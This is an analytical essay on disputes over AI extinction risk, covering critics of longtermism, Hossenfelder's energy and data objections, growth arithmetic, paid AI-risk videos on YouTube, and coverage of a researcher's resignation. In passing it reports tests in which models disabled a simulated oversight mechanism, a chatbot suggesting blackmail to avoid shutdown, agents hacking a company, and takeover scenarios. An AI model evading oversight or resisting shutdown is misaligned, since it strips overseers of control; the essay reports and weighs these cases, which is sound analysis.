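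Becker makes the same complaint about tiny probabilities in his book. He adds that the method is unreliable because slight changes in a longtermist's estimates lead to wildly different advice. Manuel Del Río Rodríguez summarised and criticised Becker's chapter on effective altruism in a post also called *More Everything Forever*. He dislikes Pascal's mugging as much as Becker does, but he doubts that anyone ignores large numbers altogether. He points out that most people refuse to kill one person to save five, but nearly everyone begins to waver when the number saved is 50, 100 or 100,000. He also thinks Becker should have said more about the movement's work on malaria and poverty, and about the large shares of their incomes that MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord give away.

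Becker takes a stronger argument from Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity. Longtermist calculations produce such large values only if humanity gets through a dangerous period and is then safe for a very long time. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries, and removing all the danger from this one would add only one. If the risk instead dropped to one in a million per century after this one, humanity could expect more than 800,000 further centuries, and making the present century safe would add about 170,000. Thorstad finds no evidence that such a drop is coming, and thinks it implausible that anyone could keep the risk near zero for billions of years. Some longtermists expect a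 well-behaved superintelligence to manage it. Becker regards that as speculation, and it is hard to see what evidence could make it more than that at present.

If Thorstad is right, longtermists lose much of their case for putting the far future ahead of everything else. But his argument doesn't change Ord's one-in-six estimate. It is in fact strongest when the risk is high, because a species that faces such odds every century is unlikely to have a long future to protect.

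Extinction warnings don't depend on concern for the far future. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1 per cent chance of killing all of them amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. Someone who gives no weight to unborn people would still want to prevent that. Longtermism adds a reason to care about much smaller probabilities, and to rank extinction far above a disaster that kills most people but leaves some survivors.

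That ranking made climate change a point of dispute. Longtermists consider misaligned AI and engineered pathogens the most probable risks, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*. A longtermist might not count a climate disaster that 15 per cent of people survive as existential, according to The Swaddle. Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change over a century at about one in a thousand. Becker writes that Ord and MacAskill are "out of step with the scientific mainstream" on what extreme warming could do to civilisation.

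Del Río Rodríguez followed Becker's footnotes to a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book and an article by Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, but found no survey of climate scientists. People discussing his post could not find one either. One of them, who had spoken to members of the UN's climate panel, thought that if expert worry is the measure of both risks, rating climate far below AI requires a double standard. Becker may be right about extreme warming, but he has not shown that climate scientists hold a mainstream view that Ord and MacAskill contradict.

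### Hossenfelder's case from energy and data

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his twenties whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would match or exceed people at nearly every mental task by 2027, then improve itself so quickly that it would cause an "intelligence explosion". Hossenfelder answered in a ten-minute video, *Is the Intelligence-Explosion Near?*, and in an article for the magazine Nautilus.

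Hossenfelder noted that Aschenbrenner had started an investment firm devoted to such AI, so it was hardly surprising that he thought it was coming soon. She still said his argument was worth considering and went through it. She agreed with much of it, including that AI would soon outsmart humans, partly because human brains are slow and make constant mistakes, and that soon after that it would do research on itself and improve its own algorithms. She disagreed about what would happen next because she thought he had underestimated two limits.

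One limit is energy. Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and on 100 gigawatts by 2030, for a trillion dollars. A typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt. He thought natural gas would be enough, and that about 1,200 new wells could supply the 100-gigawatt cluster.

The other limit is data. Hossenfelder wrote that developers had already trained their models on much of what was online, and that most of what people add each day only keeps a model up to date. AI lacks knowledge that people never write down and information about physical objects that no video shows. Aschenbrenner proposed sending out robots to gather new data, with robots also building the factories that make more robots. Hossenfelder asked where the materials for the factories would come from, since if robots were to mine them, somebody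 would have to build those robots first.

Hossenfelder's best point is that a company can't increase production of one advanced product without increasing production of everything that goes into it, and much of that involves permits, construction and people, all of which are slow. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider. She thought the robot revolution would take decades, and that only someone who had spent too long in San Francisco and Oxford could expect a 100-gigawatt cluster and a robot workforce within six years.

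Two years later, the power figures support Hossenfelder's view. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028 and less than a hundredth of his figure for 2030. To reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the largest site would have to double in power roughly every eight months for more than four years. Developers could perhaps spread one training run over several sites, but she pointed out that they have reason to keep a cluster compact, to avoid moving data around.

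Spending has grown faster than sceptics expected. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compared Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars a year with Stargate, a data-centre project announced in early 2025 that was to spend $500 billion over four years, or about a tenth of that rate. But Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion between them in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects. Not all of that is for AI, and it is spread over many sites, but a trillion dollars a year no longer looks fanciful.

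A shortage of energy or data has not stopped the models from improving either. Epoch combines many tests into a single index of AI capability, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is faster than before, but the rise has been fairly steady, and an intelligence explosion should make it keep accelerating. So far both forecasters have been partly right. Aschenbrenner correctly expected several more years of rapid progress, while the explosion that Hossenfelder doubted has not appeared in the index.

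Yudkowsky and Soares answer the energy and data objection on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Becker reviewed for the Atlantic. In *But won't we run out of data* they point to human beings, who learn from far less data than AI models do and run on about 100 watts. A 10-gigawatt cluster uses as much power as 100 million human bodies, so physics allows a mind like ours to run on much less. They add that leading AI hardware becomes 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If both trends continued, a developer could match this year's model next year with about a quarter of the energy, because the computation needed would fall by a factor of 2.8 and hardware efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.4.

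This is a good answer to anyone who thinks energy makes superintelligence impossible, but a weaker one to Hossenfelder, who was arguing about speed. Brains show that an efficient design is possible, but not how engineers could find one, and evolution took a very long time to produce ours. Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to make larger models, which is why they keep building bigger data centres. Still, a power shortage has less effect on an intelligence explosion that consists of better algorithms. Hossenfelder expects AI to improve its own algorithms, and she gives no figure for how far it could get on existing computers.

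Her data argument has a similar gap. She writes that a computer can't learn from what isn't there, but she also thinks AI could lead to huge progress in science simply by reading the whole scientific literature, which no human can, and noticing that a drug that failed against one illness might work against another. If so, AI still has a good deal to learn from existing data.

Hossenfelder ends with a list of failed predictions. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate, said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Marvin Minsky thought in the 1970s that human-level AI was a few years away, and Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion, would come within 30 years. The list is a good reason to distrust dates from people who work at the frontier. But machines have learned to do much of the work Simon had in mind since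 his deadline passed more than four decades ago, so a missed date doesn't show that the predicted technology will never arrive.

### The end of growth in 3,700 years

Becker's argument from physical limits covers a much longer period. It began as an answer to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who wants people to move into space. Bezos told an audience in Seattle in 2016 that if energy use on Earth grew by 3 per cent a year, we would have to cover the planet's whole surface in solar cells in less than 500 years (Crosscut, 2020). He fears that humanity will face stagnation and rationing without room to expand.

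Bezos's calculation is right, and even cautious. According to Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), about as much solar energy reaches the Earth in one hour as people use in a year. A year has roughly 8,800 hours, so energy use could grow about 8,800-fold before it matched all that sunlight. At 3 per cent growth a year, it would reach that limit in a little over 300 years, even with perfect solar cells.

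Becker writes that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, in 3,700 years we would be using all the energy from all the stars in the observable universe. If Bezos thinks an end to growth must mean stagnation, Becker says, he had "better get used to the idea". Tushnet quotes this line with approval in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*

Rough inputs are enough to check the figure. If energy use starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years t until it reaches a limit P is

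t = ln(P ÷ P₀) ÷ ln(1 + g).

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the stars of the observable universe give out something like 10⁴⁹. Do the Math uses a growth rate of 2.3 per cent because it conveniently multiplies energy use by about ten every century. At that rate, energy use would match the output of all those stars after t = ln(5 × 10³⁵) ÷ ln(1.023) = 82.2 ÷ 0.0227, or about 3,600 years. Becker's answer differs by a century, which is equivalent to changing the estimate of the universe's starlight by a factor of ten at most and hardly matters here. The same formula gives the earlier limits, and Bezos's 3 per cent brings all of them closer.

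| Limit | Power in watts | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that strikes the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 400 | 310 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1,340 | 1,030 |
| A galaxy of 100 billion Suns | 3.8 × 10³⁷ | 2,460 | 1,890 |
| All stars in the observable universe | 10⁴⁹ | 3,610 | 2,780 |

Growth would have to stop well before the bottom of the table, because nothing travels faster than light. After 2,460 years our descendants could have reached only stars within 2,460 light years, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. The volume of space within their reach would grow with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth.

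So endless growth is impossible, and moving into space only postpones the problem Bezos wants to escape. He could fairly reply that another thousand years of growth would be worth having. But if he claims that a civilisation must keep growing or decay, he must also accept that every civilisation will eventually decay.

None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. An epidemic's exponential growth always stops too, but sometimes only after it has run out of people to infect. The danger depends on where the growth stops and what has happened by then. Even Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster would use only half of one per cent of the power people already consume, and the Sun's output is about four quadrillion times greater than that cluster's. A machine could do a great deal of harm while staying far below Becker's ceiling. None of Carlsmith's six steps to takeover requires growth to continue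 for even a century.

AI-risk advocates have used similar arithmetic to support their own view. They argue that if growth of a few per cent a year can't last, we live in an unusual period and should be ready for growth to stop, collapse or speed up sharply before it reaches a limit. If AI made energy use double every year, we would need the Sun's entire output in about 44 years. Like Becker's figure of 3,700 years, this isn't a forecast, but it shows that a limit on growth doesn't determine how fast we might approach it. It doesn't show whether intelligence itself can be extrapolated in this way.

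### Salvation, science fiction and eugenics

Becker's larger subject is what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that if we align AI with human interests and avoid the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. In a review he reprinted in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell follows Becker in tracing this belief to people who were writing long before ChatGPT, including Vinge, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. They mixed philosophy with science fiction and hoped for immortality and humanity's spread across the galaxy. Becker calls belief in the singularity "a religion predicated on growth", according to Making New Worlds' *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, a physicist's rave review.

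The label suits some of Becker's targets better than others. It fits an executive who expects AI to cure death and fix the climate, and it fits Yudkowsky's early hopes. But Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so they are not leaving matters to technology. Becker says that nuclear war and climate change are political problems that no machine will solve for us, and a treaty against superintelligence would also be a political solution.

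In Domani, Becker said the real danger he sees is the use of the extinction story to concentrate still more wealth and power in AI companies. He said the story also makes AI seem almost superhuman and distracts from chatbots' psychological effects on users, the working conditions of people who help train them, the taking of intellectual property, and data centres' use of water and energy. He wants enforceable public rules. For example, if the European Union required companies to withdraw any model that can produce deepfake pornography, they would have to fix the problem or leave the European market.

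Becker's claim that the warnings have no scientific basis is too sweeping. In his book he draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who criticises surveys of AI researchers for undefined terms, unrepresentative samples and poorly supported numbers. These are fair objections to p(doom) estimates, but they don't apply to the uplift trials or to the laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. Those experiments are science, and a critic has to address their results, even though they don't show that AI will cause extinction.

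Becker's most serious allegation is about the origins of the ideas. He told Domani that effective altruists, rationalists (the online movement around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong) and others who share the ideology have a "eugenic logic" that treats intelligence as a single quantity that can be measured and increased. He also says that some people in these circles support race science, the pseudoscience of innate differences in intelligence between races, and pronatalism, the campaign for more births, which he considers a new form of eugenics.

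If all of this is true, it would be a good reason to avoid those circles or refuse them money, but it would not make AI any safer. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which medical researchers use every day without endorsing his views on breeding. Farrell compares the prophets of AI to the alchemists whom Emperor Rudolf II paid to look for the Philosopher's Stone. The comparison is funny and partly deserved, but physicists have since learned to turn one element into another by methods no alchemist imagined. An old hope that sounds foolish may still be achievable.

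An idea's origin matters in two situations. First, people may believe something for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, such as the fear of death that Becker thinks drives much of this movement. Their belief is then poor evidence, and we have to look at their arguments instead. Second, an argument may contain a false assumption carried over from its source. If the case for AI takeover depended on intelligence being a single number, it would fail, because intelligence is not a single number. Some versions do rely on that assumption, but Carlsmith's does not. He asks only whether AI systems will beat people at particular tasks that bring power, and researchers can test those tasks one at a time.

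Becker also warns against "engineer's disease", the belief that expertise in one field, usually a technical one, makes a person an expert on everything. The warning also applies to critics with physics degrees. The reviewer at Making New Worlds admits to having felt this belief, because physics students learn to work everything out from first principles.

Becker's argument is stronger when it concerns what people do with an idea. A writer who finds the philosophical case for longtermism very strong concedes, in *Longtermists are perceived as power-seeking*, that "ideas can be both correct and dangerous." A government that came to believe in superintelligence might hand control of it to a few companies, or seize it. Hossenfelder thinks governments underestimate how much power a superintelligence would give its owner, and that once they realise this, they will take over the technology and severely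 restrict its use. She accepts that keeping such a machine aligned with human values is a serious problem, but she wrote in Nautilus that we should worry about people using AI to rule the world before we worry about AI trying to do so itself.

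## Science video channels and paid AI-risk content

Hossenfelder makes much of her case on YouTube, where AI-risk advocates now also pay for videos that argue theirs. Critics object that some of this money goes to channels that viewers trust to teach them science.

The main dispute concerns *We've Lost Control of AI*, a 2025 SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain. Hank Green, an author and one of the best-known science communicators on YouTube, presented it. SciShow makes short videos explaining science and had almost 8.5 million subscribers in August 2026, according to the Australian university UTS (2026).

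### SciShow and ControlAI

ControlAI needed Green's audience because its own was small. All the videos on its channel drew just over 8,000 views between them in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), while the SciShow episode drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people get much of their information from creators. The group openly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence on the front page of its website, *Superintelligent AI*, which also has a "take action" button.

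Viewers could find out about the sponsor. Green recommended ControlAI at the end of the episode, and the description encouraged people to sign up for the group's campaign tools. Even corbin, a hostile commenter on a web forum, wrote that ControlAI "was definitely credited in one Hank Green video". SciShow has also worked with another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. The description of SciShow's *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, which was online by October 2025, opens with a notice that the episode "was produced in partnership with" the institute, then directs viewers to the institute's article on why we can't just switch off a dangerous AI.

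That wording identifies the partner, but a viewer can't tell from it whether the institute chose the subject, read the script or could ask for changes. Neither SciShow nor ControlAI appears to have published the fee for Green's episode or said who approved the script.

In an ordinary sponsorship deal, a company pays for a minute or two inside a video that the channel would have made anyway. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs*, an essay published on 3 December 2025, argues that Green's episode was different: "The video itself is the advertisement." This describes the format fairly, since the episode was about the sponsor's cause and ended with the sponsor's appeal.

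The essayist also noticed that Green read out the one-sentence extinction statement from 2023 almost word for word but left out "extinction". The essayist suspects that he wanted viewers worried enough to click through to ControlAI but not worried enough to ask questions. But ControlAI's own page used the word three times, which suggests that the group didn't dictate every line. Green's opinions might explain the omission better, because he said in April 2026 that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Whatever his reason, he relied on the signatories' authority while leaving out the extinction risk they had warned about, and a science channel ought to correct that.

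The essay makes its own error when it says that the document signed by several Nobel winners was a different one, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which lists engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment among its dangers and doesn't mention extinction. Green had described the signatories of the 2023 statement correctly, since Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, both signed it and won Nobel prizes the following year.

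Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, answered SciShow with a video called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. He disputed Green's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, his use of OpenAI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an example from Anthropic's safety tests. He also thought the episode played down problems that people can already see. Among viewers who discussed Brown's video online, some agreed that language models could never lead to human-level AI, while one complained that Brown had shown only that he disliked the Manhattan Project comparison, not that it was inaccurate. The episode's general point has held up at least on mathematics, where leading systems have since achieved gold-medal results.

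Brown had looked into ControlAI after it approached him about a collaboration, and he said it felt to him like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". That description fits badly with ControlAI's aim, which is for governments to forbid the superintelligence that the leading companies are trying to build. The essayist agrees with Brown but adds that ControlAI's funding is opaque, which is a better reason for suspicion. Two of the AI-risk movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. The critics don't show that either man paid for the SciShow episode. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told the Washington Post, in a story the Inquirer ran, that advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies.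 But he also thought many of them risked being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

Green replied to the same newspaper that he wants to expose his viewers to a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a summary titled *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, his main worry is that a handful of companies control how billions of people understand the world, through recommendation systems and chatbots. So ControlAI doesn't seem to have bought his opinion. But his defense is weaker for people who watched only the SciShow episode, because they heard just one of these views, and a campaign group had paid for it.

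### Who writes the script

The best record of a sponsor's part in a script comes from a different channel, Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers. The channel says its writer Arthur Frost wrote a video with Miotti, the head of the sponsor, ControlAI, adapting *The Compendium*, a written case for extinction risk. ControlAI then gave "extensive feedback" over several rounds. The video follows AI from today's chatbots to systems with "God-like capabilities" and argues that these would pose a significant risk of extinction. This doesn't show that Miotti had the same role at SciShow, but ControlAI has sought and obtained that much control over a script at least once.

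Advocates themselves publish the channel AI in Context. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism, runs it and employs its presenter, Aric Floyd, so the money comes from the charity's donors. The channel's first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. The film has passed 10 million views, more than five times as many as the SciShow episode had in April 2026.

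When it announced a later film, 80,000 Hours said that Floyd, the director Phoebe Brooks and an outside scriptwriter would all work on scripts. The team wanted to go through "the whole argument" for existential risk from loss of control at least once, so it adapted Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. He also talked to three people who, according to the announcement, hold a range of views on the book: congressman Bill Foster, former Trump AI adviser Dean Ball and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team had technical advisers, said that it didn't agree with everything in the book, and asked viewers to point out what it had missed. Advocates can evidently make room for disagreement, but nobody independent of 80,000 Hours has the final say, so the organisation still chooses which views to include.

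ControlAI recruits viewers for a political campaign, while 80,000 Hours sends them to a web page where they can learn more, build skills or look for opportunities. One supporter complained that 80,000 Hours should also tell people how to help without working in AI safety. The 80,000 Hours team asked viewers for likes and comments too, to get YouTube's algorithm "on our side".

A viewer who has never heard of 80,000 Hours may not realise that AI in Context belongs to an organisation with a cause. Such a connection is easy to disclose. In *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi*, Woodhouse told his readers that his job was to make YouTube videos for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies.

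### What sponsors can change

Sponsors influence which topics creators cover. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required its dozen or so fellows, one of whom had previously made videos about books, to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The rule allowed videos on workplace automation, and Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok, mostly covers AI and jobs. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. It is unclear whether SciShow would have covered AI risk without a sponsor, but Green's unpaid interviews suggest that he would have done so eventually.

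There is less evidence about the choice of experts. While watching Green's episode, the essayist noted three of its sources, the AI company Anthropic and two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer says that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". The article cites no survey for this, and the word "imminent" makes the statement easier to agree with. But a presenter who appeals to "leading AI experts", as Green did, should mention that experts disagree. Nobody outside SciShow and ControlAI knows which of them picked the sources. SciShow links to a list of references under its episodes, including the Future of Life Institute one, so viewers can check the facts its writers used, but not what the writers considered and dropped.

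Omitted objections are the hardest kind of distortion to prove. A sponsor might not even have to ask for a cut, because a channel that hopes for another deal already has a reason not to embarrass the sponsor. This is a familiar problem with sponsorship, and it may have happened at SciShow, but critics have inferred it from the finished video and have no draft or email that shows it.

Creators can benefit from alarming viewers even without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched at first. Then he found another detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. This is his own account of a single video, and YouTube might have begun recommending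 it for some other reason. Still, a creator could conclude from the view counts that more alarming titles attract more viewers. The new title was based on a scientific paper, but it could still mislead people because the experiment was a simulation and nobody was murdered.

*We've Lost Control of AI* has the same fault, because it presents something most advocates only fear as having already happened. SciShow's episode with the Future of Life Institute had a calmer title and about 195,000 views when a tracking site recorded it, roughly a ninth of the later count for Green's video. The titles may explain some of the difference, but so may Green's fame, since a less famous colleague presented the other video. A campaign group that judges its spending by views has good reason to prefer the more frightening title, and so does the channel it pays.

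### Money from opponents of regulation

Groups that want fewer rules for AI have also paid creators. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. Its client was Build American AI, a non-profit with ties to Leading the Future, the political fund to which the Brockmans gave $25 million. The agency offered a deal to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she exposed the campaign in WIRED, as Obsolete recounts. OpenAI denied supporting the campaign directly.

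The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Influencers first slipped praise for American AI into posts about family routines and productivity. Later they were to warn that Chinese progress threatened American jobs, data and security. *The Influence Machine* quotes a sample script that ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" The agency looked for creators with left-of-centre audiences, particularly women who post about family and lifestyle. Some early posts were labelled as ads, but it wasn't always clear who had paid for them.

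This was worse than the SciShow deal in one important respect, because someone watching a mother talk about her morning routine had little reason to suspect a political campaign. Green told SciShow viewers which group to look up, and they could read on its website that it wants superintelligence banned. But both deals relied on the trust a creator had built up on other subjects, and the SciShow episode isn't acceptable just because another deal was worse.

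Viewers don't seem to care much which side the money comes from. The Verge's *Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money* reports that fans also turned on several filmmakers who promoted the AI video platform Higgsfield, although those promotions were product advertising and had nothing to do with regulation.

Advocates can fairly point out that their opponents have more money for politics. *The Influence Machine* puts these political funds at $140 million, most of it unspent. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's media programme would take more than a century to spend that much, and its monthly budget would buy only 20 of SM4's TikTok videos. But this compares one small programme with an election fund, very little of which has gone to influencers. Over the past decade, wealthy donors have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants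 to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI is serious, and they began funding influencers only recently. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

David Sacks, who now has his own political fund, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, who runs the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, says heavy funding of both camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist at a time when civil rights need more attention.

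### Warnings without a sponsor

Some well-known communicators have given the warnings airtime without a known sponsor. Green says nobody sponsored his hour-long conversation with Soares. The essayist accused Green of "gushing" over his guest, but also noticed that he kept asking questions Soares didn't seem to like. He judged the sponsored SciShow episode more harshly than the interview. Tyson's call for a treaty against superintelligence also had no known sponsor. Payment can't explain why Green and Tyson took up the subject, though it may explain why so many smaller creators did at about the same time.

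In August 2026 viewers noticed that Green had used generative AI to write a script, and many felt betrayed. He admitted it and published a policy on how he would use AI in future. UTS reports that Adam Ragusea, another popular YouTuber, asked what the professional standards are for "the kind of work that Hank Green does, that I do". A similarly short policy on sponsors could tell viewers who paid, who chose the subject and who could change the script. Rational Animations has already published most of this information about its video with ControlAI.

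## The Coxon resignation and Philip Ball's case against the coverage

The AI extinction warning that spread furthest in 2026 had no known sponsor. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his post had more than 150 million views two days later. That is about 15 times as many as 80,000 Hours' film about AI 2027 has had.

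Philip Ball, a science writer with a doctorate in physics, objected that reporters covering the story treated the people who build AI as the only experts on it and repeated a probability that nobody had explained. He also disliked the phrase "gone rogue", which he thought excused a company for what its software had done.

### What Coxon and Hubinger claimed

Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before 2030, and that he had heard the same fear from senior people who sound calm in the press. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic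 was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend.

Ball called Coxon a junior researcher, and Hiltzik wrote in his Los Angeles Times column that Coxon had left Anthropic after a few months. Coxon himself claimed three years of research. Both durations are right, because the three years include his time at OpenAI. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reports that he spent over two years on a technical team there. He moved to Anthropic in 2026, hoping for more emphasis on safety, according to *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. Since he spent most of the three years at OpenAI, Coxon is mainly a witness to what people there think. Hubinger is the better witness for Anthropic, since he still works there.

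Coxon's original post had 150 million views, and Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so neither figure shows how many people saw the post.

Coxon was more careful in interviews than his post suggested. TVN24 reports that he told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction. He said that at worst they could break into computer systems and perhaps seriously damage infrastructure, but that they aren't clever enough to outwit humanity. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he thought might begin soon. Infostart's *Egy lemondás, amely megrázhatja az MI-piacot* (2026) reports his view that, in the most aggressive scenarios, people could lose control by the end of 2027. Hubinger also considered the risk from current models small. Both men were talking about later systems, so critics can't refute them by listing the mistakes today's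 chatbots make.

Forlini objected instead that Coxon offered no proof. Coxon named no project that someone could stop, published no emails and proposed no law. Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who had exposed the campaign to pay influencers, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Coxon did tell CNN that people in the industry would like an international body to enforce a reasonable pace, so he had some remedy in mind. But Forlini is right about the evidence, because Coxon reported in his post what his colleagues believed but gave almost none of their reasons.

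### Newsnight and Congress

Hinton gave Hubinger's estimate its best-known endorsement on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September. He told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate because nobody has ever created beings that may soon be smarter than us. He then said that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 per cent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Derbyshire replied, "Wow… oh my God." The BBC quoted her reaction on X but left out Hinton's caveat.

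Senator Bernie Sanders told Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts were saying this. That month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Common Dreams reports that in November, after Meta's head of AI also warned about losing control, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass such a ban. He again cited Hinton, this time for his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

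Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist and particle physicist at the University of New Hampshire, disagreed, writing that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the people to fear are the "technofascists" who control the software. Most of the other critics don't go that far. The lines Common Dreams quotes from her post include no reasons, so readers can't check her denial any more than they can check Hubinger's number.

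### Who counts as an expert

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, unlike the critics who called the 2023 statement a sales pitch, although he thinks alarm may also work as marketing. He mostly blames the interviewers. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause our extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent episode in which OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. Ball thinks the next question should have been "That's all you've got?" That would have been a fair question, since hacking a company is far less than causing human extinction.

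Ball thinks the same deference produces hype. Hassabis, who like Hinton has a Nobel prize, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball says this exasperates people who actually develop drugs.

Ball's account of Newsnight is unfair to Derbyshire, though. He wrote in Prospect that she "could respond only with" her stunned exclamation, but the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) shows that she went on to ask how AI could kill us all. When Hinton said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating, she told him she did want to know and asked for one example. Ball's criticism does hold for the 10 per cent figure, because she did not ask where it came from in the exchanges that news sites printed.

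People who fear superintelligence can share Ball's complaint about airtime. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that it was "long past time" for public discussion to stop taking its cues from the AI industry. He had noticed that Meta's head of AI warned of catastrophe without offering to slow down.

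Interviewers would do better to ask people who have trained large models what their colleagues believe and how often the results surprise them, and to ask other people whether a virus could kill everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave useful testimony of the first kind that week when he said that the results of large-scale training often surprise researchers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the big AI companies, makes a similar distinction. He thinks Coxon can speak about the state of mind inside the companies, but sees less reason to trust their staff on how the wider world works.

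Ball also tries to lower Hinton's standing by pointing out that few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that we see consciousness where there is none because we associate language with conscious minds. But a machine does not need to be conscious to be dangerous. Ball himself mentions Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by crunching numbers, though nobody seriously thought it was conscious. The same reply applies to the TechCentral.ie columnist's argument that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it lacks a mind.

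### From superintelligence to extinction

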